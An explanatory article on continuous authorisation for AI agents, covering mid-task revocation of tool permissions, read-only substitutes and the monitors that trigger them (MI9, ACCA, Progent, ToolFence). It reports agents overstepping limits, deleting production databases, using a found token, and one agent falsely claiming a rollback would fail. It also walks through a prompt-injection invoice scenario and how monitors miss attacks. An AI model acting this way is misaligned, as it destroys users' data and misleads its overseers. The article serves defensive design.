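# Continuous authorisation for AI agents: revoking tool permissions during a task and substituting read-only variants

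## Agents, tools and permissions

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and calling tools over many steps. A tool is an operation the agent can request by name with arguments, such as searching a database, sending an email or paying a bill. A language model on its own only produces text, so its mistakes affect the outside world through tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a survey by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. A growing share of those tools act on the outside world.

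Most systems set an agent's permissions, such as access to a mailbox, database or bank account, before the task starts and leave them unchanged regardless of what the agent reads along the way. Continuous authorisation means repeatedly deciding what the agent may do during the task, using current information. Such a system can downgrade a tool that has become too risky, revoking it and in the same step offering a weaker one, typically a read-only variant that returns information but cannot change the protected data.

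### How a tool call travels

An accounts agent at a fictional company processes supplier invoices every month using six tools. `read_mail` opens messages in the accounts inbox, and `fetch_web` retrieves a web page. `query_ledger` looks up entries in the company's books, `update_ledger` changes them, and `pay_bill` sends money through the bank. `run_shell` runs any command on the machine that hosts the agent, which is convenient for converting files but will cause problems later in this example.

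The harness is the software between the model and these services. It shows the model its tools, carries out its calls and returns the results. Suppose the agent needs last quarter's payments to a printing firm. The harness has already added each tool's name, a one-sentence description and the arguments it takes to the model's input. The model produces structured text that names `query_ledger` and gives a supplier and two dates. Nothing reaches the ledger until the harness parses this text, attaches a credential and sends the request. The ledger service checks the credential, runs the query and returns some rows. The harness adds them to the model's input, and the model continues. A payment follows the same steps, except that the service moves money instead of running a query.

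The model doesn't need to see the credential, and in a careful set-up it never does, because the harness or a gateway behind it holds the secret. According to Surapani and colleagues' survey, a static API key is a bearer secret, which means that anyone who presents it gets in and the service cannot tell the intended agent from a hijacked one. An OAuth-type delegated token (the mechanism behind "allow this app to access your account") is narrower because it carries scopes, such as permission to send email. But the scope doesn't specify which task the email belongs to or who should receive it. A valid credential therefore shows that a call came from a known piece of software, but not that anybody wanted that particular call.

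Agents also come across credentials that nobody meant to give them. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, with a single call to the cloud provider Railway (Live Science, *'I violated every principle I was given'*). The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'*, which relies on the founder's posts, adds that the agent had run into a credential mismatch and used an API token it found elsewhere in the system. Nothing restricted what the token could do. Railway later recovered the data. It also conceded, in a blog post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, that its API had run such deletions immediately while its dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo them; the API now has the same delay. The accounts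 agent could find unintended credentials through `run_shell`. If the shell can read configuration files, the agent can obtain any keys stored in them, and the list of six tools then no longer describes what it can do.

### Instructions and permissions

Suppose the company wants a manager to approve any payment above £5,000. It can put this rule in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of the task, or it can add a check to the harness that returns an error when the amount exceeds £5,000. The instruction changes how likely the model is to request a larger payment, while the check makes the request fail without changing that likelihood.

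An enforcement point is a component that can refuse a call before it has an effect, which a prompt cannot do. Surapani and colleagues accept that models trained to rank an operator's instructions above a stranger's propose fewer unauthorised actions. They object to relying on this training because its effect is probabilistic, cannot be verified against every hostile input, and leaves no record of a policy decision to audit. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports similar guidance from security specialists at AWS and the SANS Institute, who write that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden" and rank default-deny at the tool call as the most critical pattern. Under default-deny, a call goes through only if a rule permits it.

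Deciding where to put the enforcement point is harder. Surapani and colleagues list six places, from a guard right beside the model to the service at the far end, and find that points closer to the model have more context about the task but weaker control, while those closer to the resource have stronger control but less context. The bank that receives a `pay_bill` request can block it outright, but has only a valid credential and an amount to judge it by. The harness has a record of everything the agent has read, but its check on `pay_bill` doesn't stop a shell command that contacts the bank directly.

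In July 2025 an agent from Replit, which builds software from plain-language requests, deleted a customer's live database after being told to make no changes. The customer, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, had been building an app with the agent for nine days and had declared a freeze on changes. SaaStr's *Replit’s New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, the customer's own account, counts eleven warnings in capital letters. The deleted database held 1,206 executive records and about as many company profiles. The agent then told Lemkin, falsely, that a rollback would not work, and he recovered the data himself (Fortune, 2025). When questioned, the agent said it had panicked at empty query results, but this explanation deserves little weight because the agent had just been wrong about the rollback. The deletion was possible because the app kept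 its development and live data in one database, and the agent still had permission to write to it during the freeze.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote in a post that NDTV reproduced that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible", and promised a refund and a postmortem. Eleven instructions had not prevented the deletion. Replit began to separate development from production databases automatically, at first in a beta version according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. It also improved its rollback and started work on a planning-only mode, though SaaStr doubts in its account that this mode would enforce a freeze. According to *Development and production*, part of Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads its data through a replica, a read-only copy that can lag slightly behind the original. The agent's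 changes to the structure of the development database still reach production when the user publishes, but only after the user has approved them.

So Replit arrived at a permanent read-only variant. The agent starts every task with it, so nobody has to withdraw permissions midway. This is the simplest arrangement and probably the best where it fits, but it does not fit the accounts agent, whose job is to pay bills and change the ledger.

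### A suspicious invoice

The accounts agent is halfway through the month's work, with some invoices paid and others only entered, when it opens a message containing a supplier's invoice. The invoice includes a paragraph stating that the supplier has changed banks, and that the assistant processing this message should update the account number and settle the balance today. The request may be genuine, since suppliers do change banks, but they rarely address instructions to software.

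The invoice is untrusted content, which is text that someone other than the user or operator may have written. If the paragraph is an attack, it is a prompt injection, meaning instructions that are hidden in untrusted content and that the model may obey. These attacks work because the model receives the operator's rules, the user's request and the invoice as text in the same input, with no reliable boundary between instructions to follow and text only to read.

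Surapani and colleagues treat this as a failure of authorisation, specifically a confused deputy problem, in which somebody tricks a program into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. Their worked example also involves invoices. A user authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but the restriction to reading does not carry over. The payment tool receives a valid credential and executes the payment. No check fails, because every check concerns who is calling, and the caller is the right one.

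The damage therefore depends less on how clever the attacker's text is than on what the agent can do when it obeys. Filters and training make obedience less likely, but an attacker can try again. Suppose, hypothetically, that a defence stops 98 per cent of attempts and that the attempts are independent. An attacker who sends fifty malicious invoices then has a chance of 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, about 64 per cent, of getting at least one through. That risk might be tolerable if the worst outcome were a garbled summary, but not if the agent can call `pay_bill`.

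The accounts agent also goes against the AWS and SANS guidance, which warns against any single agent that combines sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate outside the organisation. It has the ledger, the inbox, and both `fetch_web` and `run_shell`.

### Refuse, ask or stop

The company could respond to the invoice without any downgrade. The lightest response is to refuse the one call, so that the enforcement point rejects the payment to the new account, returns an error and changes nothing else. This works well when a rule can identify the bad call. But the model still has the other tools and the hostile paragraph in its input, and it may next make an innocuous-looking `update_ledger` call that changes the supplier's bank details for a payment run next week.

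The system could ask a person to approve an action. AWS and SANS recommend a human checkpoint for every high-impact action, however confident the system is. Surapani and colleagues consider "Allow this action?" a nearly useless question; the reviewer needs to see the operation, its arguments and the content that influenced it, and needs choices beyond yes and no, such as approving once or narrowing the scope. People approve mechanically when asked too often, but if they are asked too rarely, the question may come after the irreversible step. Someone also has to be available to respond.

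The company could instead stop the agent. The AWS and SANS guidance recommends circuit breakers, which suspend an agent once it crosses a threshold, without waiting for human confirmation, on the grounds that an agent will not pause over a warning as a person might. Containment then revokes credentials, blocks outgoing traffic, disables the tools and restricts data, all at once. This seems right for a confirmed attack, but it is disruptive as a response to an odd paragraph in one invoice. The month's work halts with some bills paid and others half entered, and whoever takes over has to work out which are which.

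### The MI9 proposal

Wang, Singhal and colleagues, who work in model risk management at the bank Barclays (one is also at Columbia University), propose a more graduated response in *MI9* (2025). MI9 is a framework that sits around an existing agent, watches its behaviour and intervenes while it runs. Its four levels of containment are listed below, with what each would mean for the accounts agent.

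| Level | What MI9 does | The accounts agent |
|---|---|---|
| State-preserving monitoring | Keeps the agent fully working, collects more signals and adds human checkpoints for high-risk decisions | All six tools stay; a manager confirms risky payments |
| Planning intervention | Lets the current task finish but blocks new plans and changes of goal until someone reviews them | The agent completes the current task and then waits |
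| Tool restriction | Revokes categories of tool and substitutes safer ones | `pay_bill` and `update_ledger` go; `query_ledger` stays |
| Execution isolation | Moves the agent to a controlled environment with simulated tool responses | `pay_bill` returns a realistic confirmation and moves no money |

Tool restriction in MI9 downgrades an agent's access by supplying "safe alternatives or read-only variants where possible". A continuous authorisation system carries out the restriction and can revoke permissions mid-task. In an example in the appendix, a retail banking agent attempts system configuration outside its role, so MI9 revokes its administrator privileges and enforces a read-only policy. If the restricted agent has started subagents, the revocation may have to extend to them, or the agent could use them to get around it. Termination remains available for critical violations once the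 graduated options have failed.

Wang and colleagues prefer this to killing the process because an abrupt stop can itself do harm. A trading agent stopped mid-task may leave positions unhedged, exposed to price movements that a second trade should have offset. Stopping an agent that oversees risk could disrupt supervision across a trading desk. Wang and colleagues also mention corrupted state and unfinished critical tasks.

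The argument is persuasive for the oversight agent, which mostly needs to read, but weaker for the trading agent, because hedging a position requires write access. An agent without write access can't place the second trade, and neither can one that has been shut down. In another appendix example, a trading agent starts spawning subagents at three times its normal rate during peak trading, and MI9 revokes write access to the trading tools and switches on simulation. Any open position stays open. The agent keeps its record of what it was doing and can still look things up, so it can at least report the exposure to a person who can act. Similarly, if the downgrade arrives after `pay_bill` has sent the money and before `update_ledger` has recorded it, the accounts agent can describe the mismatch but can't correct it.

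The usefulness of that remaining ability has to be tested, but MI9's evaluation scores detection and intervention on synthetic traces and does not measure task success. The paper also gives little detail on how to build the substitutes. The existing `query_ledger` is an obvious substitute for `update_ledger`, and a company could replace `pay_bill` with a lookup of past payments. `run_shell` is harder to replace because the same command line can read files, change them and contact outside servers, and a list of permitted tool names cannot separate these uses.

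## Authorisation as a decision made throughout a task

MI9 can revoke `pay_bill` halfway through the month's invoices only if some component rechecks the agent's permissions after the task has begun. Surapani and colleagues favour complete mediation, an old security principle under which a system checks every attempted access at the point of use instead of relying on a broad credential granted at the start.

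Checking every call helps, but how much it helps depends largely on what the system checks the call against. Suppose a gateway in front of the accounts agent's tools has two rules: `pay_bill` may send up to £5,000, and `update_ledger` may edit supplier records. The suspicious invoice contains instructions to change the supplier's account number and settle the balance. The gateway would block a payment of £9,000, but if the balance is £4,200, the agent can change the account number and pay the bill without breaking either rule. Both calls would have been ordinary an hour earlier, but the agent has since read a stranger's instructions, and neither rule depends on what the agent has read.

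A gateway that can change an agent's permissions during a task may block an edit to bank details. When the agent opens an invoice, the gateway revokes its permission to edit those details, so the `update_ledger` call fails.

| What the accounts agent does | Permissions fixed at the start | Every call checked against fixed rules | Every call checked against changing permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
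| Pays £9,000 | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Edits bank details before opening the invoice | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Edits bank details after opening the invoice | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Pays £4,200 after a manager has cut the limit to £2,000 | Succeeds | Succeeds under the old limit | Fails |

The last row adapts a case from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) discusses the case, in which a procurement agent obtains authorisation for a purchase, the user's spending limit then falls, and the purchase goes ahead on the old authorisation. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) points out that the appropriate permissions can also change when nothing about the agent has. A coding agent that moves from testing a change to publishing it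 has the same model and tools, but its mistakes will now affect other people.

A fixed rule can allow an action at one point in a task and refuse it later, because the facts the rule depends on can change. For example, under the rule "refuse changes to bank details once the agent has read outside mail", an agent could change bank details in the morning but not in the afternoon if it had read an outside email in between. Security researchers had worked out this idea well before there were AI agents.

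### Usage control

Jaehong Park and Ravi Sandhu developed usage control, or UCON, in the early 2000s. In most earlier access control models, the system made one decision, before access began. Under UCON, the system can also decide during use, and it stops the use if it is no longer allowed.

The decision can draw on authorisations, which are tests on attributes of the user and the resource, such as a spending total. It can draw on obligations, which are things somebody must do, such as confirming a payment. And it can draw on conditions, which are facts about the surroundings, such as whether the company's fraud desk has raised an alert. Attributes may change as a result of the use itself. A simplified rule of this kind for the accounts agent would be:

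```
permit pay_bill(x) at time t if and only if
    paid(t) + x ≤ limit(t)     (authorisation)
    and confirmed(x)           (obligation)
    and alert(t) = no          (condition)

after the payment:  paid ← paid + x
```

If the monthly limit is £20,000 and the agent has paid out £17,000, a confirmed bill for £2,500 passes and brings the total to £19,500. A second, identical bill then fails under the same rule, because it would take the total to £22,000.

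That is a decision before use. A decision during use needs something that lasts, and most tool calls are over in moments. For an agent, the thing that lasts is usually the standing permission, such as write access to the ledger for the afternoon. The system evaluates the rule again whenever one of its inputs changes and withdraws the access the first time the rule fails. (A `run_shell` command that runs for an hour is an exception, since there the system might have to interrupt the call itself.)

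Shajari credits UCON with establishing that authorisation need not be a one-time decision, and notes that later systems such as U-XACML implemented repeated decisions in working policy engines. He asks more broadly how much agents should be allowed to do at all, given what is now known about them.

### Evidence that stops applying

Shajari's proposal, Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization (ACCA), starts from an authority ceiling, the most that the responsible person or organisation has allowed the agent to do. The agent's effective authority, meaning what it may do at a given moment, must stay within this ceiling. Shajari defines this limit with a containment order, in which authority A is contained in authority B, written A ⪯ B, if A is no more permissive than B in any respect that the system governs. These include the actions the agent may take, the resources it may touch, the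 value of each action, the approvals it needs and its degree of autonomy. If A ⪯ B, B permits every request that A permits.

The order is only partial. One permission might let an agent pay up to £1,000 without asking anyone, while another lets it pay up to £10,000 after a manager approves. Only the first allows an unsupervised payment of £500, and only the second allows an approved payment of £8,000, so neither contains the other. Moving the agent from one to the other therefore narrows its authority in one respect and widens it in another.

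Under ACCA, effective authority rises and falls beneath the ceiling partly according to evidence about the agent, such as the results of an evaluation. A piece of evidence e counts at time t only if

valid(e, t) and applicable(e, conditions at t).

A test report is valid while it is authentic and has not expired, and applicable while current conditions match those assumed in the report. Evidence that is both valid and applicable can support claims, such as that the agent is safe to act unsupervised. A policy then determines which permissions the agent gets based on the supported claims.

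Suppose the company tested the accounts agent on invoices from its British suppliers, found few mistakes, and so let it pay up to £5,000 by itself. Then the company buys a German firm, and invoices start arriving in another language and currency. The test results are still accurate, but they don't cover these invoices, so they no longer support the claim that the agent makes few mistakes. The limit therefore falls, even though the model, prompt, tools and credentials haven't changed.

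Shajari tests a trading version of this in a prototype built on the open-source project AI Hedge Fund and connected to a simulated broker. The ceiling is $30,000 per order, and the policy initially lets the agent place live orders of up to $10,000 by itself. When the market moves outside the conditions in which the agent was evaluated, the order limit drops to $1,000 and the agent may only propose simulated orders for a person to approve. The agent regains its earlier authority when the market returns to normal. As a control, the test also changes the dashboard's colour theme, which does not affect the permissions.

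Another scenario applies two policies to the same evidence under the same conditions. The cautious policy sets the limit at $1,000 and ends live trading, while the more tolerant one sets it at $5,000 and lets live trading continue. So even a perfect account of the evidence would not determine how much authority an agent should keep, because someone still has to decide how much risk to accept.

All of these are scripted scenarios in one trading domain, and the same research effort produced the framework, the software and the tests. The test code supplies each change directly, so the results show that the software follows its own rules, but not that a deployed system would detect a market disruption in time or that anyone would have thought to record that the original evaluation assumed a calm market. Shajari acknowledges that a change nobody observes leaves the old authority in force, and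 that the method cannot discover dependencies nobody declared.

He also does not compare ACCA with a simpler design, in which an engineer writes a rule that cuts the limit when volatility passes a threshold. A finance manager could write the equivalent rule for German invoices in a minute. ACCA's added complexity would be justified if such rules became too numerous to maintain by hand, but nobody has yet measured whether it saves any of that work.

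### Why narrowing can be automatic

An agent's permissions can be treated as the set of calls it may make. If a new set lies inside the old one, whoever approved the old set has already approved every call in the new one. A system can therefore narrow permissions on weak grounds, or even by mistake, without enabling any call that was previously off limits. Widening permissions does not have this protection. A proposal to let `pay_bill` send money to a new account could come from an honest need or from a hostile invoice, and both reach the system through something the agent has read.

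*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) builds this asymmetry into a mechanism. In its running example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that has arrived by email. A language model writes the initial rules from the user's request alone, before it can see anything an attacker might have written, and these rules allow only a search for that email. The agent then finds that the list includes summarising recent mail and posting the summary to the user's Slack, a workplace messaging service, so a language model proposes new rules that add tools for reading mail and posting messages.

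An SMT solver, a program that works out whether a logical formula can be satisfied, now checks whether the proposed rules would allow any call that the old ones would not. It finds several, so the update waits for approval. Later the agent learns the user's Slack name, and the next update restricts messages to that recipient. The solver finds no newly allowed call, so the restriction takes effect at once. One of the emails then contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if the rule-writing model follows it and proposes adding `send_email`, the solver classifies the update as an expansion, and an approver can turn it down.

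The solver compares what the rules allow, not how they are worded. Deleting a prohibition, for example, shortens a policy but may widen what it allows. Replacing one tool with another also counts as an expansion, and Zhang and Zhang likewise require evidence before any such change. As a result, the set of allowed calls can only shrink or stay the same between approvals, a property Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

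On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with injected instructions, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent with GPT-4o as the agent. These runs automatically approved every expansion as a deliberate worst case, so the 1.0 per cent reflects the quality of the generated rules and the check on each call, not the approval step. Rules written from the user's request and left unchanged had already reduced the figure to 2.5 per cent. Denying every expansion was slightly more secure than approving them all, and having a person review the initial rules and each expansion reduced successful attacks to zero.

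Only 6 per cent of the updates were expansions, which suggests that a reviewer would have little to do. This figure may make the method look slightly better than it is, because Shi and colleagues allowed non-sensitive read-only tools throughout the AgentDojo runs, so the agent never had to ask for them. A long task with many updates could also still interrupt its user several times.

Narrowing an agent's permissions can also cause harm, as MI9's half-hedged trading agent showed. Shajari describes authority-denial attacks, in which somebody plants alarming signals so that the system keeps cutting the agent's authority. For example, someone who wanted the accounts agent to stop paying its suppliers could send it a stream of odd invoices. Shajari suggests asking for corroboration when the evidence is ambiguous and responding immediately only to well-established failures, but he hasn't tested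 this against an attacker.

### Tasks that turn out to need more

An agent that can only lose permissions will eventually get stuck on legitimate tasks. In the to-do list example above, nobody could have known from the user's request that the task involved Slack. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives another example, in which a user asks for a reply to an email with a particular file attached. The agent may first have to search a cloud drive and look through several candidate files, and the initial plan may have left those steps out. Sometimes the agent also has to follow instructions from someone other than the user. For example, a website may email a one-time code and tell the agent to enter it on a confirmation page, and the agent can't log in otherwise.

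One of the defences Li and colleagues compare, ToolFilter, picks the tools for a task at the start and removes the rest. With Alibaba's Qwen3-max as the agent and no attack under way, it reduced the success rate on AgentDojo tasks from 66.3 to 48.3 per cent. ToolFilter also ignores a call's arguments, so the missing tools may not explain the whole loss. Still, many companies would switch off a defence that lowered the success rate on ordinary tasks by 18 percentage points.

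Zhang and Zhang describe the choice as a three-way tension. A broad grant lets the agent finish but gives it more authority than it needs. A fixed narrow grant eventually stops the work or brings back the constant requests for approval. Letting permissions follow whatever the agent claims to need doesn't resolve the tension, because an attacker who controls the agent also controls its claims.

ToolFence handles this with pending proposals. A language model first compiles the user's request into specific permissions, each covering a tool, the kind of effect, the number of uses and where the important arguments must come from. When the agent attempts a call that these permissions don't cover, the controller refuses it and records a proposal. The controller adds a permission for that call within that task only if a separate language model reviews the proposal and approves it. The agent must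 then attempt the call again, and the controller checks its arguments, the stage of the task and the remaining budget before letting it through.

With this arrangement, Qwen3-max completed 64.3 per cent of the attack-free AgentDojo tasks, only two points below the undefended agent, and the attack success rate fell from 21.2 per cent to zero. ToolFence was much less effective on AgentLAB, where attacks unfold over a long series of plausible steps. There, the success rate fell from 76.3 per cent to 29.4 per cent. The reviewer that gave approval in these experiments was a small language model, GPT-4.1-mini. It works in isolation from the agent, but the proposal it reads can contain values that came from an attacker.

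This is where the ceiling becomes useful. In Zhang and Zhang's model the user fixes a ceiling B when granting authority, and the system computes the active permissions at time t as

P(t) = P_proposed(t) ∩ B.

The intersection removes everything outside B, whether the agent, the reviewer or the evidence put it into the proposal, and only a new grant from the user can replace B. If the agent can produce the qualifying evidence itself, for example by passing tests that it ran, B is the only limit that holds against an attacker. A tighter guarantee has to depend on something the session cannot produce, such as an independent evaluator or a new human signature.

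For the accounts agent, the company could set a ceiling that permits payments only to bank accounts that were in the ledger on the first of the month. Even if a reviewer were fooled into approving the fraudulent account, the payment would fail. If the supplier really has changed banks, someone must issue a new grant, presumably after telephoning the supplier, which a careful finance department would do anyway. The ceiling delays some legitimate work, but only a small and predictable part of each month's total.

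Zhang and Zhang prove that no protected effect can exceed the ceiling, under conditions that the accounts agent doesn't fully meet. The monitor must check every such effect before it happens, the agent must be unable to alter the monitor, and the monitor must never underestimate what a call can do. That last condition is easy to meet for a payment request but not for a `run_shell` command.

Widening an agent's permissions need not always involve a reviewer. Progent lets users approve expansions in advance for particular tools, such as those that only access trusted local data. ToolFence lets through a limited number of previously reviewed local reads if their arguments come from the user. It excludes reads whose address came from a web page, since fetching that address could itself serve the attacker. Such exceptions seem a reasonable way to reduce interruptions for tools that only read the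 user's own data.

### What deployed policy engines check

Companies can already buy or download software that checks each tool call. Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a request by its principal (who is asking), its action, its resource and a context record that can hold further details, such as the arguments of a tool call. Cedar policies either permit or forbid requests. A matching prohibition overrides any permission, and a request that matches no policy is denied. Shajari notes that AWS's AgentCore Policy can apply Cedar to each request an agent sends through a gateway. Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose policy engine with its own language, also evaluates structured requests against policies and any data the operator has loaded.

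Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests, so the same request, policies and data produce the same decision whether the agent has been reading the company's own records or a stranger's invoice. With ordinary rules about tools and amounts, it would block the £9,000 payment but allow the change of bank details.

A policy engine that keeps no history can still take part in continuous authorisation if another component keeps it. The harness could record whether the agent has opened outside mail and include this value in the context of every later request. A single Cedar policy could then forbid `update_ledger` whenever the value is true. The harness has to set the value itself because a hijacked agent might omit it. Shajari proposes a similar arrangement for Open Policy Agent, in which a separate system works out the agent's current authority and supplies it as data. He warns that copies of this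 data can lag behind the original, so an engine may keep permitting calls for a while after the agent has lost the right to make them.

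## Deciding when an agent's behaviour justifies a downgrade

A policy engine such as Cedar can refuse `update_ledger` based on a value that another component supplies. That value is easy to determine when it records a fact, such as whether the agent has opened outside mail. It is harder to determine when it records a judgement that the agent is behaving suspiciously, because the judgement may be wrong, and a mistaken refusal can leave the month's invoices half processed.

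MI9, the framework from Barclays, uses three signals to determine when to replace an agent's tools with read-only variants. For one of them, a single request can be enough, as when the retail banking agent attempted system configuration outside its role. The other two come from many actions taken together.

### Forbidden sequences

Wang and colleagues write rules about sequences as finite-state machines. A finite-state machine is a small program that is always in one of a few states and moves to another when a particular event occurs. MI9 runs a separate copy for each agent. One example is a rule that a bank transfer needs a manager's approval within 60 seconds:

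```
idle               -- agent calls the transfer tool -->  awaiting approval
awaiting approval  -- manager approves within 60 s  -->  accepted
awaiting approval  -- 60 s pass without approval    -->  violation
```

A violation goes to the part of MI9 that chooses a level of containment. But MI9 starts timing when the agent calls the transfer tool, so if the harness forwards the call at once, MI9 detects the violation a minute after the money has left. To prevent the transfer, the harness would have to hold the call until the approval arrives. In another of the paper's examples, however, an agent runs a market analysis, contacts a client and tries to execute a trade, and MI9 blocks the trade because the sequence lacks the required sign-off.

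Events can reach MI9 late or out of order. Wang and colleagues claim that very late events can make it miss violations but never report false ones, which seems wrong for a rule with a deadline. If a manager approves before the deadline but the record of the approval arrives after it, MI9 times out and reports a violation that never happened.

A state machine also detects only the sequences that somebody wrote down, and Wang and colleagues typically keep these under ten events so that people can audit them. Within that limit, written rules can be fast and accurate. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) tests a rule-based monitor that raised no alarms on 200 benign dialogues and added a median of 1.8 microseconds per event. Other rules do much worse, and *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a result in which formal monitors raised alarms on 29.3 per cent of benign runs.

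### Drift from a baseline

MI9's other signal is a change from an agent's normal behaviour, including how often it uses each tool, so it doesn't require a list of forbidden sequences. MI9 records a separate baseline for each goal, because an agent preparing a year-end audit should behave differently from one that pays bills. A hijacked agent could exploit this by announcing a new goal, so MI9 checks any announced change of goal against the agent's behaviour and outside context before adopting a new baseline.

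MI9 compares two patterns of tool use by calculating their Jensen-Shannon divergence. Suppose the accounts agent's calls normally divide as in the first column below, and today's divide as in the second. The third column is the average of the two.

| Kind of call | Baseline, P | Today, Q | Average, M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading mail | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Querying the ledger | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
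| Changing the ledger or paying | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The divergence measures how far P and Q each lie from M:

```
D(P, M) = sum of p × log2(p / m)
        = 0.40 × log2(0.40/0.40) + 0.50 × log2(0.50/0.35) + 0.10 × log2(0.10/0.25)
        = 0.125

D(Q, M) = 0.110   (by the same formula)

JS(P, Q) = (0.125 + 0.110) / 2 = 0.117
```

A result of 0 means the two patterns are identical, and 1 means they have no kind of call in common. MI9 compares the result with a threshold that adapts to how much the agent's behaviour has varied in the past. For continuous measurements such as response times, it uses the Mann-Whitney U test instead.

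A divergence of 0.117 could come from an attack or equally from an agent working through a backlog of invoices it had already checked. The fraud in the suspicious invoice takes only two calls, one to change the bank details and one to pay. Adding these to 200 ordinary calls produces a divergence of about 0.0002. Comparing only the last 20 calls would make them more visible, but a window of that size would contain four or more writes about 13 per cent of the time even if nothing were wrong, assuming calls are independent. Drift detection is therefore better suited to gradual changes, such as another of MI9's examples, in which a compliance agent raises fewer and fewer alerts while its stated goal stays the same.

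Experiments on other systems show the same weakness. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) describes a monitor that learns the normal range of various statistics from earlier runs. It missed only 3 per cent of 295 failures in the video game Seaquest, but it responds to change whether or not the program fails. Thresholds also may not carry over to a new model. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a rule developed on GPT-4o-mini detected only 6 of 18 drifting dialogues with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A second rule detected 11 with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but it also raised false alarms in 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 dialogues without drift. A company that updates its agent's model will probably need to set its thresholds again.

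Wang and colleagues treat drift as a risk factor, not a violation, and it may lead to closer monitoring or a review of permissions. For instance, if a trading agent's position sizes keep drifting while its goal stays the same, MI9 limits them pending human review.

### From a signal to a level of containment

Under MI9, agents in higher risk tiers face stronger containment for the same violation. MI9 sets each agent's tier using an Agency-Risk Index, which scores twelve capabilities from 0 to 3 and divides the total by 36. The capabilities cover how independently the agent acts, how much it adapts and how much it retains between sessions. If the accounts agent scored 20 points, its index would be 0.56, which would put it in the third of four tiers.

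The appendix then scores the context from 1 to 3 on five scales. On the scale for financial exposure, a potential loss below $10,000 scores 1 and one above $100,000 scores 3. The other scales cover business impact, regulation, time pressure and how hard the damage would be to reverse. The general formula selects the containment level with the highest probability given the agent's tier, the context and the organisation's policy. Wang and colleagues don't explain how to estimate these probabilities or combine the five scores, and the formula has no separate term for what the agent did. Their example for an investment bank is more concrete:

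| Agent | More monitoring | Tool restriction | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Strays more than two standard deviations from its strategy | Accesses an unauthorised instrument | Holds a position above 150% of its limit |
| Research | Accesses data in an unusual pattern | Puts proprietary information in a client document | Attempts outside communication |
| Client service | Takes over five minutes to respond | Uses language that breaches regulations | Accesses an account without authorisation |

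A company could adopt a table like this immediately, but it treats every signal as certain. It doesn't distinguish an unauthorised trade recorded in a reliable log from one that a detector flags as possible, and it doesn't weigh the consequences of being wrong.

### What MI9's evaluation measured

Wang and colleagues evaluated MI9 on 1,033 synthetic scenarios, 362 of which contained no attack. They compared it with two combinations of existing software, each pairing Open Policy Agent with a tool that records an agent's actions.

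| Measure | MI9 | OpenTelemetry + Open Policy Agent | LangSmith + Open Policy Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations detected | 99.81% | 93.98% | 68.52% |
| Violations with an early warning | 67.2% | 34.1% | 10.7% |
| Violating attempts blocked | 57.8% | 11.6% | 2.0% |

MI9 detected nearly every violation but stopped fewer than three in five. This gap matters because a downgrade can only prevent violations that have not yet happened.

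The detection rate itself is weak evidence. Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios, generated the logs and judged the results. The generated events followed MI9's own format, including events for an agent's goals and plans that the two baselines don't record. Real agents may not expose their planning so clearly, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this would leave MI9 with blind spots. Only nine scenarios involved privilege escalation, one of the main dangers continuous authorisation is meant to address.

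The evaluation did not test substituting read-only variants on its own. A "successful prevention" could come from any level of containment, and the scores don't include task success. The paper describes and illustrates the downgrade but provides no evidence of how well it works.

Its reported false positive rate of 0.0121 per cent also needs care, because Wang and colleagues divide false alarms by all alarms instead of by all harmless scenarios. That share depends on how common attacks are, and about 65 per cent of these scenarios contained an attack.

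### When most alarms are false

Suppose the company runs 10,000 agent sessions and 10 of them are harmful. Its detector catches 95 per cent of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |
| Total | 109.4 | 9,890.6 | 10,000 |

The detector raises about 109 alarms, and only 8.7 per cent of them are right. In general, if a fraction π of sessions is harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the share of harmless sessions flagged, then

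share of alarms that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of these detectors and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16 and 86 per cent of the test samples. They then trained their own detectors on a benchmark of synthetic agent sessions and applied the formula above. One detector ranked a random hijacked session above a random harmless one 88 per cent of the time, which is good by the usual measure, but it would raise 12.2 false alarms for every true one if 2 per cent of sessions were hijacked. A monitor released by Meta, which prompts a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request, did better on recorded AgentDojo runs. At the same 2 per cent rate, about a third of its alarms would be right with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as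 the model, and fewer than a tenth with Llama 3.3 70B.

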